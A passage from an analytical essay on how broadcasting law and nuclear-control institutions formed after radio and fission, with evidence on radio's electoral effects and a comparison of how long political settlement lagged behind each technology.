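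Radio was also much easier to control than print. Luther's opponents could not close every press in the Empire, but a country in the 1920s had only a limited number of powerful transmitters, all at known locations. Two stations on the same frequency would interfere with each other, so someone had to decide who could broadcast. Radio might therefore have opened a critical juncture in broadcasting law, the wider political order, or both.

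### Three ways to control the airwaves

In 1922 the British Post Office persuaded rival makers of radio sets to form a single British Broadcasting Company, funded partly by a licence fee from listeners. Officials wanted to avoid the crowded airwaves of the United States. During the General Strike of May 1926, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the company. The cabinet left it alone, but the company's head, John Reith, still kept the leader of the Labour Party off the air. At the start of 1927 the government replaced the company with a public corporation, the BBC, which had a monopoly, carried no advertising and was supposed to be independent of ministers.

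The United States had hundreds of private stations. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, assigned their frequencies until April 1926, when a federal court ruled that he could not punish a station for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. About 200 new stations opened in less than a year, and many interfered with one another. The Radio Act of February 1927 created a commission to give private stations temporary licences if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 transferred this power to a permanent body, the Federal Communications Commission. While debating that act, the Senate voted 42 to 23 against reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations.

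In Germany the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) reports that these companies at first chose their own programmes, mostly music, literature and lectures. In 1929 nationalists campaigned for a referendum to reject the Treaty of Versailles, which had imposed reparations on Germany. The government responded by adding political news slanted in its favour, and it denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. In 1932 the conservative chancellor Franz von Papen began to remove the private shareholders and put all broadcasting under the state, and Hitler took over this system within months.

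The sociologist Paul Starr attributes such differences to politics, arguing in *The Creation of the Media* (2004) that political choices shaped modern communications as much as inventions did. *A Review of Paul Starr's The Creation of the Media* (Neem, 2004) describes the book's central idea as "constitutive choices", which leaders make at critical moments and which then direct how people use new technologies. *The Ghost of Telecommunications Past*, another review, notes that the book contrasts the United States with Canada and European countries, which chose very different policies.

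Earlier choices about the telegraph and telephone help explain how Britain and the United States handled radio. The United States had a public post office but left the telegraph and telephone to private companies. The British Post Office had run the telegraph since 1870 and later took over most of the telephone system, so it already had officials who expected to supervise radio. This history explains less about Germany, where the post office was as powerful as Britain's but governments went much further in dictating the news. Postal history can explain who owned the transmitters, but the weakness of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, better explains why its ministers wanted to control what people heard.

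The British and American choices lasted. The BBC had no domestic competitor in television until 1955 or in radio until 1973, and listeners' licence fees funded it throughout. The Communications Act, though much amended, is still the basis of American broadcasting law. German state control of radio ended with military defeat in 1945. In the western zones, the Allies then gave control of radio to regional public broadcasters so that no central government could command it.

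### Radio before and after Hitler became chancellor

The best evidence on how radio affected elections comes from Germany, because the political content of its broadcasts changed abruptly in 1929 and again in January 1933. Adena and colleagues calculated signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain between them and the locality. They also had local figures on radio subscriptions from 1931 to 1933. They used difference-in-differences to compare how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

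| Election | Nazi vote | Political content of radio | Estimated effect of radio on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | Almost none | |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | For the government | Down 4.1 points |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | For the government | Down |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | For the government | Down |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | For the Nazis | Up 2.9 points |

Radio's effect on Nazi party membership changed similarly. Radio had no effect on membership before 1933 and increased it afterwards. It also had no apparent effect on political outcomes from before 1929, which makes it less likely that places with good reception already differed in some way that mattered.

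The estimate for March 1933 is less secure than the earlier ones. The Nazis were also closing opposition newspapers, attacking Social Democratic meetings and arresting Communist leaders. If they did this more thoroughly near the transmitters, many of which were in large cities, repression could account for some of the apparent effect of radio.

Elections stopped measuring opinion once the Nazis had banned all other parties, so for later years Adena and colleagues counted anti-Semitic letters that Germans sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. They also counted Jews whom the authorities deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Both numbers were higher where people were more exposed to Nazi radio. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers identified partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the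 Black Death of 1348 to 1350.

In places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, Nazi radio reduced both the letters and the deportations. The broadcasts must therefore have changed some listeners' minds, and not always in the direction the Nazis wanted. Merely telling people who already hated Jews that nobody would punish them for acting on that hatred could not have made people elsewhere less willing to cooperate.

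### Whether radio brought Hitler to power

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that without radio his party could not have taken power or used that power as it had. Historians disagree about how seriously to take the claim, since he was boasting about his own department.

Radio did not bring the Nazis to power. Their vote rose from 2.6 to 37.3 per cent while the government kept the party off the air and broadcast news against it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 through negotiations between Papen and President Hindenburg, a few weeks after an election in which the Nazis had lost votes. If anything, radio reduced their support. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent in 1930, close to the Social Democrats' 24.5, and might have had a say in choosing the chancellor more than two years earlier.

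The Great Depression explains the timing of the Nazis' rise much better than radio does. The governing parties had a stable majority until 1930. After the Wall Street crash of 1929, American lenders recalled their short-term loans to Germany, and by early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work. Defeat in the First World War also mattered, because it left the republic with reparations and a treaty that nationalists could campaign against. But defeat cannot explain the timing by itself, since the Nazis were still a tiny party ten years after the war ended. A fascist leader could also take power without radio, as Benito Mussolini did in Italy, where he became prime minister in 1922, two years before regular broadcasting began.

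Goebbels had a better case about how the Nazis used power, although even here radio was probably not decisive in 1933. In March the Nazis and their nationalist allies together won 51.9 per cent of the vote. Adena and colleagues attribute 2.9 points of this to radio. Without those points, the Nazis and their allies would have fallen just short of a majority, unless some of those voters had chosen the allies instead.

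But parliament gave up its power through the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws alone. The act needed the votes of two thirds of the members present and passed by 444 to 94. The Nazis' 2.9 percentage points were worth about 19 of the 647 seats. If opponents had held all 19, the act would still have passed by 425 to 113, with 79 per cent of the vote. Stopping it would have taken far more votes, most obviously those of the Centre Party, which supported the act, and of the Communists, whose deputies had been arrested or were in hiding.

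### Father Coughlin and Roosevelt

Access to American radio depended largely on private stations, because no government controlled radio news there as ministers did in Germany. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in the 1920s and turned to politics when the Depression came. CBS dropped him in 1931 because he refused to tone down his attacks on bankers. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network. He could not have done this in Britain, because the BBC sold no airtime.

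Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, puts Coughlin's weekly audience at 30 million. Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt at first but had turned against him by the 1936 presidential election. Places near his transmitters may have differed from others, so Wang compared counties whose signals would have been similar over flat ground but differed because of hills along the way.

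Roosevelt's vote share was about 2.4 percentage points lower in counties where exposure to Coughlin was one standard deviation higher. Exposure to stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. Wang reached a similar conclusion by comparing how the vote in the same counties changed between 1932 and 1936, as Coughlin turned against Roosevelt. As in Germany, the effect of radio depended on the content of the broadcasts.

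In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28 per cent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Most studies of news media find persuasion rates between 6 and 20 per cent. Any such rate depends on knowing how many people listened, and one of the main sources is a 1938 poll that asked Americans what they remembered listening to before the election. The estimated effect on the vote is more reliable than the persuasion rate because it doesn't require audience figures.

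Roosevelt won 61 per cent of the vote in 1936 and every state but two, so Coughlin did not come close to changing the result. But his influence persisted after the National Association of Broadcasters moved to take him off the air in 1939, and the places most exposed to him still gave Roosevelt about 3 points less in 1940 and 1944. By the late 1930s he had become openly anti-Semitic, and cities with more exposure to him were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization.

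### How radio changed who received relief

Radio could also affect politics without persuading anyone to change sides. Strömberg studied a relief programme that spent $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak supported about 16 per cent of Americans. State governors divided the money among counties, and Strömberg argues that they had reason to favour counties where more people owned radios, because a promise wins votes only from people who hear about it.

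In his model, two candidates for governor each promise every county some amount of spending per person, z. If people within a county are alike, a candidate does best by choosing amounts for which

σ × t × f × u′(z) = λ

in every county. Here σ is the share of residents who hear the promise, t is the share who vote, f measures how many are close to undecided, and u′(z) is the value they place on an extra dollar. The left side is roughly the number of votes per person that another dollar would win. If it were higher in one county than in another, the candidate could gain votes by moving money there, so it must equal the same number, λ, everywhere.

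Suppose a candidate promises spending to two counties with equal populations and equally many undecided voters. In the first, 60 per cent of people hear the promise and 70 per cent vote, and multiplying these shares gives 0.42. In the second, 30 per cent hear it and 60 per cent vote, which gives 0.18. If people value an extra dollar half as much when they already receive twice as much, the candidate should promise the first county $70 of every $100.

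The actual differences were much smaller, since people could also learn about promises in other ways. Across about 3,000 counties, Strömberg found that each additional percentage point of households with a radio was associated with 0.62 per cent more relief spending. Higher turnout accounted for only 0.07 of this, and the rest came from listeners' readiness to respond to promises. A county one standard deviation higher in radio ownership received 11 per cent more relief spending. These figures come from his 1999 draft, but the published article, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg 2004), reports the same main finding.

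Counties with many radios might have attracted more relief for other reasons, such as having local officials who were better at asking for it. Wealth does not explain the link, since governors gave less to wealthy counties, and adjusting for income and wealth made the link clearer. Strömberg also found that counties received about 2 per cent less for each additional percentage point of adult illiteracy. He interprets this as another sign that uninformed voters receive less, but southern states also used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting, and governors could safely ignore people who had no vote.

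Roosevelt used radio for his "fireside chats" to the public. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, finds that after the 1935 chat, which promoted new social policies, spending on durable goods rose significantly in cities with more exposure to it. This suggests that people believed him, though spending is weaker evidence of political influence than voting.

### Broadcasting law and the wider order

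Radio triggered a critical juncture in broadcasting law. Few British people owned a set in 1922, so on a strict reading Britain fails the timing test. But the Post Office already knew from America what unregulated radio would be like, much as governments know about a weapon once they have seen it demonstrated. In the United States, about a quarter of households had a set when Congress acted. Interference between stations is a better explanation than any outside shock for why both governments had to make a decision. All these countries adopted radio within a few years of one another, so we cannot compare places with and without it. Real alternatives existed, including the non-profit channels that the Senate rejected, and the British and American systems lasted for decades.

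The case that radio triggered a critical juncture in the wider political order is weak. The Depression explains the collapse of German democracy better than radio does, and before 1933 the Nazis did worse in areas that radio reached. Radio ownership was also more common in the United States than in Germany, yet American democracy survived. The Nazi dictatorship fell within twelve years because other countries defeated it in war. Control of the broadcasts changed how people voted, but other events determined who gained that control.

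The table counts radio as being in wide use once about a quarter of households had a set. The dates are approximate.

| Country | Wide use | Settlement of broadcasting law | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1930 | 1927, when the BBC becomes a public corporation | −3 |
| United States | 1927 | 1934, with the Communications Act | 7 |
| West Germany | 1933 | 1949, when regional public broadcasters have taken over from the Allies | 16 |

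Britain's lag is negative because the government settled the rules before most people had a radio. Stations needed frequencies from the start, so governments could not delay regulation for decades the way they had with factories.

Britain and the United States kept their basic political institutions, so only Germany has a lag between the spread of radio and a lasting new political order. West Germany adopted a lasting democratic constitution in 1949, 16 years after radio came into wide use, and East Germany joined it under that constitution in 1990, after 57 years. The war and the division of Germany determined both dates, so neither lag shows how long politics took to adjust to radio.

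## Nuclear fission and the institutions of 1945 to 1957

Governments had several years to watch radio spread before they decided who could broadcast. By contrast, most people first learned that nuclear fission could be used in war when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, which releases energy and neutrons. The neutrons can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction can power a generator or a bomb.

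| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 28 March 1946 | The State Department publishes the Acheson-Lilienthal report |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the United Nations |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
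| 8 December 1953 | President Eisenhower gives his "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| 30 August 1954 | Eisenhower signs a new Atomic Energy Act |
| 25 March 1957 | Six European countries sign the Euratom treaty |
| 29 July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into being |
| 1 July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 5 March 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force |

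Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had settled who would control fission at home, but international control took more than two decades to establish and remained partial.

### Civilian control in the United States

The army had run the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb, and wanted a large role in postwar atomic policy. In October 1945 its allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress and eventually Truman rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument that many of the project's scientists promoted. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that December.

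Supporters of civilian control almost lost their advantage in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the news increased support for military control and that Truman gave way to public opinion. Congress compromised by adding a committee through which the armed forces could object to decisions. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history.

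The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a commission of five civilians ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The commission took over the wartime factories, laboratories and staff on 1 January 1947. Congress admitted in the act's opening section that nobody could yet determine how atomic energy would affect society.

Civilian control of the programme has lasted, although presidents moved most finished weapons into military custody during the 1950s. But the 1954 act ended the government's monopoly by letting private companies build and run reactors under licence. It also made nuclear technology easier to share with other countries.

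### Plans for international control

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946.

The first detailed American plan came from five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Countries could operate safer reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could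 gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory.

This plan is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the officials who oversaw it. The report argues for international ownership on the grounds that inspectors can find an illegal plant more easily than they can prove that a lawful one is being misused. A secret bomb programme would also need several illegal plants, and inspectors would have to find only one to expose it.

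Suppose a secret programme needs a mine, a refinery, a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. If countries may run all four for peaceful purposes, inspectors might have a 10 per cent chance of detecting misuse at each, which gives them a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, chance of catching the programme. If only the Authority may run them, inspectors might have a 40 per cent chance of noticing each illegal one, and the chance of catching the programme rises to 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. This assumes that the four chances are independent. A government that could hide all four sites in one closed region would be much harder to catch.

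The plan also had a technical weakness. It relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which was supposed to make the fuel useless for bombs unless someone went to great trouble to remove the added material. Zaidi and Dafoe call this idea highly speculative and note that it never worked as hoped. Licensed reactors would therefore have needed much closer inspection than the plan provided for.

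Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but left more room for private industry. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

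Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed this order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. Critics objected that governments would be punishing themselves. At the end of July Gromyko answered that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there, so it could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

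The table compares these plans with the agency that governments eventually created.

| Design | Who runs dangerous plants | What happens to violators | What happens to American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | The Authority | Left open | The United States gives them up in the final stages |
| Baruch | The Authority | Punishment without a veto | The United States disposes of them once controls work |
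| Gromyko | National governments | National penalties, and sanctions subject to veto | The United States destroys them within three months |
| IAEA, 1957 | National governments or companies | Loss of assistance, and a report to the Security Council | Nothing |

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

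### Whether international control was a real alternative

The strongest evidence that international control was possible is that the American government officially proposed it while it alone had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that no other weapon drew such far-reaching proposals in the 1940s. American policy was also unsettled. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize in return for cooperation. By September 1945 he favoured a simpler bargain: the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to use its own bombs.

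The public was just as divided. In surveys that September, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

A different negotiator might have offered better terms. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan asked it to give up both before the United States gave up anything important. Baruch also spent much of the negotiation on the plan's veto clause. Delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, and American critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, since other countries could go to war against a violator whatever the Security Council decided. Historians largely conclude that Baruch's team preferred no agreement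 to further concessions.

British leaders were divided too. Churchill, who lost office in July 1945, had thought the bomb could keep the Soviet Union in check. In August his successor, Clement Attlee, argued for joint action with the United States and the Soviet Union. But the Atomic Energy Act then ended most of the wartime nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

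Better terms would probably not have persuaded Stalin. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer. Stalin showed some flexibility in November 1946, when he let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, add international inspection to the Soviet proposals. Molotov had asked for this because the Americans were criticizing its absence. Holloway thinks the Soviet leaders wanted an alternative that looked reasonable, and doubts that they expected or even wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

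Spies also made an agreement less attractive to Stalin, because they were already giving him some of the knowledge that the Americans might have traded. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, was one of several people who passed on technical information. A paper from the Wilson Center describes how Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, drew up requests for the information he needed. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of this espionage changed American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Katherine Sibley for the view that it damaged trust and Gregg Herken for the opposite view.

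Inspection was an even harder problem. The United States needed enough access to be sure that nobody was secretly building a bomb, but the same access would have shown American generals which Soviet sites to target. Stalin strongly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. This seems right, because although Baruch's tactics may explain why the talks collapsed so quickly, a gentler plan would still have required Stalin to admit inspectors and abandon a programme he had made a priority. But the evidence about Stalin is incomplete, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones and the United States never tested him with an offer to disarm first.

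International control was a serious proposal, but it did not come close to being adopted, so it was not a near miss in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have succeeded only in radically different circumstances. They cite one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

Some people in the United States and Britain favoured using force to prevent a Soviet bomb. They included several American generals and, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where the Soviet plants were, and its public did not want another war.

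Writers disagree about when the opportunity for international control ended. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the end to the Soviet test of 1949. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy (OSTI) history, considers the plan dead by early 1947. The earlier date fits the evidence better, since by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

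### From ownership to safeguards

By the time Eisenhower spoke to the General Assembly in December 1953, Britain had tested a bomb too. He proposed that governments contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stocks to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. His proposal was much easier to accept than Baruch's plan because no government had to hand over a plant or open its whole country to inspectors.

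The IAEA, founded in 1957, was meant to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to check that countries did not divert its help to military uses. Its inspections, known as safeguards, covered only the materials and plants that it supplied or that governments agreed to place under its supervision. A country could therefore accept inspection of one reactor and build a bomb elsewhere. The agency never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, because most countries preferred to deal directly with suppliers such as the United States.

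The Euratom treaty came closer to the ideas of 1946, though only for France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It made their common institutions the legal owner of fissionable material and gave them their own inspectors. But the companies and governments that held the material could use it much as they liked. The treaty also exempted material meant for defence, and France tested a bomb in 1960.

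The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed much of the gap in the IAEA's powers. Members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but, if they joined, had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

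### Why domestic control came so quickly

The most obvious reason is the shock of Hiroshima. Congress had ignored railway overcharging for years, but nobody could ignore a weapon that had destroyed a city. Scientists could also explain the danger with an authority that few critics of the railways had.

Ownership probably mattered just as much. In 1945 the American government already owned the bombs, the reactors and the plants that made their fuel. No company had a profitable reactor to lose, so none had reason to spend twenty years fighting regulators in court, as the railways had done. The main dispute was between soldiers and civilians within the same government, and Congress could settle it with one law. The new commission also inherited an administration that the army had spent three years building.

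The small number of people and places involved made control easier. A bomb required uranium, which seemed scarce, and huge plants that were hard to hide. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that a trust run by the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. He relied too heavily on this when he predicted, as he usually did, that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union found enough uranium and built one in four years.

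Some of these advantages became obstacles in negotiations between countries. The monopoly let the American government regulate fission at home without bargaining with private owners, but it made a fair exchange with the Soviet Union very difficult, because the United States had bombs to give up while the Soviet Union had only secrets. Having few actors helped little when either of the two most important could block an agreement. The United Nations also had no existing inspectors, factories or troops to take over, whereas the civilian commission had taken over the army's plants.

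### How much was due to the end of the war

The Second World War ended within a month of Hiroshima, so it is the most important rival explanation for the institutions that followed. The war clearly explains much of the wider international order. Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic bomb test, so public alarm about fission played no part in creating the Security Council or its veto.

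The war also made bold proposals easier to take seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that its horrors persuaded many people that ordinary politics had failed. They also argue that postwar rebuilding gave the United States unusual influence. The alliance provided a place to negotiate, at least for a few months. But the allies' quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, which were part of the same postwar settlement, helped destroy the trust that an agreement required.

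But the war's end does not explain why governments singled out atomic energy and proposed nothing similar for bombers, tanks or poison gas. Without fission, they would have had no reason to create a civilian commission or to propose international ownership of uranium mines. The most reasonable conclusion is that fission explains the nuclear institutions themselves, while the war explains the rivalry that kept them weak and much of the speed with which governments proposed them.

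The United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain and Canada all put atomic energy under state control by the end of 1946, whether or not they had a bomb. Such different governments would probably not have made the same choice unless the danger and cost of fission had pushed them strongly towards it. They differed more over who within the state should be in charge. The United States chose civilian commissioners, while Stalin chose Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police.

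The domestic case therefore meets most of the criteria for a critical juncture. Everyone knew what the weapon could do before Congress acted, no other shock explains the law as well, and the army's bill was a real alternative. Comparing countries provides weaker evidence, since they all learned of the bomb at the same time. Arrangements for international control were also open to change, but the most far-reaching alternative was probably never achievable.

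The lags below start in 1945, when the bomb became widely known, although only one country could use it.

| Settlement | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian control in the United States | 1946 | 1 |
| Licensed private reactors in the United States | 1954 | 9 |
| Euratom and the IAEA's limited safeguards | 1957 | 12 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968, in force from 1970 | 23 to 25 |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty best marks the date of an international settlement because both superpowers supported it and its members made it permanent in 1995. It settled which of its members could have nuclear weapons, but not how many they could build.

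For nuclear power, unlike bombs, the institutions came first. When the first large American nuclear power station started up in December 1957, Congress had already written the licensing rules and the IAEA was open.

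## Has the lag between technology and settlement been shrinking?

The full list of cases gives some support to the idea that politics now adjusts to new technology much faster than it once did, but the support is weaker than it first seems. Some comparisons do show a large difference. For example, Congress decided who would control fission within a year of Hiroshima, while the princes and cities of the Holy Roman Empire took 55 years after presses became common to reach the Peace of Augsburg.

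### The cases side by side

The last column of the table gives lags based on other reasonable dates, or on other countries with the same technology.

| Technology and institution | Wide use | Window opens | Settlement | Lag in years | Other lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and religion in the Holy Roman Empire | 1500 | 1517 | 1555 | 55 | 75 to 193 |
| Gunpowder and the territorial state | 1450 | No clear date | 1648 | 198 | Up to 365 |
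| Factories and the vote in Britain | 1830 | 1830 | 1928 | 98 | 88 to 157 |
| Railways and the unification of Italy | 1850 | 1859 | 1870 | 20 | 15 to 95 |
| Large companies and federal regulation in the United States | 1870 | 1886 | 1937 | 67 | 36 |
| Radio and American broadcasting law | 1927 | 1926 | 1934 | 7 | −3 to 16 |
| Fission and control within the United States | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 | 1 | 9 |
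| Fission and international control | 1945 | 1945 | 1970 | 25 | 12 |

The stirrup is excluded because it probably did not trigger a critical juncture. If we take the 1970 treaty as the settlement for fission, seven cases remain, and the later technology had the shorter lag in 16 of the 21 possible pairs. If the order were random, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time. Without gunpowder, whose lag is the hardest to date, the later technology had the shorter lag in 10 of 15 pairs, and a pattern at least that strong would appear by chance almost a quarter of the time.

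The size of the change depends even more on the dates. The Peace of Augsburg came 100 years after Gutenberg's Bible of 1455, and the Peace of Westphalia came 193 years after it. For fission, the lag was 1, 12 or 25 years, depending on which institution counts as the settlement. Comparing 193 years with 1 therefore suggests a dramatic acceleration, while comparing 55 with 25 suggests a modest one.

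A bigger problem is that the older and newer cases involve different institutions. The older cases mostly concern religion, territory and the vote. Radio and fission have short lags partly because writing rules for transmitters or uranium is a much smaller job than deciding who can vote.

If the table had included the international telegraph convention of 1865 instead of Italian unification, it would not support the claim that international agreement has become faster. Twenty states signed the convention in Paris about fifteen years after the telegraph came into wide use, and the union they founded still exists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years longer. Telegraph rules were easier to agree on because no government's survival depended on them, so the comparison doesn't prove that lags have grown.

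### Technologies do spread faster

Economists have much better evidence on a different lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that this lag averaged 47 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, or 45 years in the version they published in 2010. Throughout the two centuries they studied, newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention, so the acceleration began long before computers.

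In 2026 Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Both studies infer the date of arrival from how use grew afterwards. In a simplified version, the logarithm of a technology's use, y, is

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term grows quickly just after a technology arrives and slowly later on. Take the telephone, invented in 1876, and set β₃ to 1. If it reached a country after 20 years, this term raises use by about 3 per cent between 1930 and 1931. If it arrived after 50 years, the term raises use by 25 per cent. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore indicates a late arrival.

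| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues estimate that lags shrink by about two thirds for each century later a technology was invented. In advanced economies, where most of the political cases above took place, they estimate that lags shrink by about half. Solar power and electric cars are clear exceptions. The figure for 4G is also less impressive than it looks, because it measures how many people a network covers rather than how many use it.

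Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* finds that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. But Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (2014) finds that the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they eventually use each new technology has widened, even as the gap in arrival dates has narrowed. A technology can therefore reach a poor country early and still take decades to affect most people there.

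Politics also affects the speed of adoption. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted new technology faster when international power was less concentrated. They argue that this is because leaders who fear their rivals become more willing to overrule domestic groups that would lose from the change.

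None of this measures how quickly institutions respond, because the adoption lag ends before the political lag begins. Suppose one technology takes 60 years to come into wide use and a settlement follows 40 years after that, while a later technology takes only 10 years to come into wide use and its settlement also follows 40 years after. The time from invention to settlement falls from 100 years to 50, although the political lag has not changed.

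### Ogburn's cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the political delay its best-known name, cultural lag. He argued that tools and machines usually change first, and that laws and customs suited to the old technology survive for a time after they stop working well.

His most careful example was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. To estimate when the country first needed it, he applied a death rate of about one per thousand, based on 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was already enough to justify a law. He dated the need to between 1850 and 1870. Nearly all the highly industrial states had a compensation law by the end of 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

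Ogburn attributed the delay to obstacles such as state legislatures that met only every two years. He also thought reform was slow when one group, such as injured workers, needed it but the whole society had to approve it. Ignorance could not explain the delay, since Germany had adopted a solution in 1884.

Critics attacked Ogburn's idea of cultural lag as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception. They had a point, because deciding when a country *needed* a law means deciding what good policy would have been, and many employers in 1870 would have said that no law was needed. Measuring the lag from when a technology came into wide use is less controversial. Ogburn did not claim that lags were getting shorter. He thought they had become a serious problem only in modern times, because inventions now came so often.

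### Perez's cycle and Ding's slow diffusion

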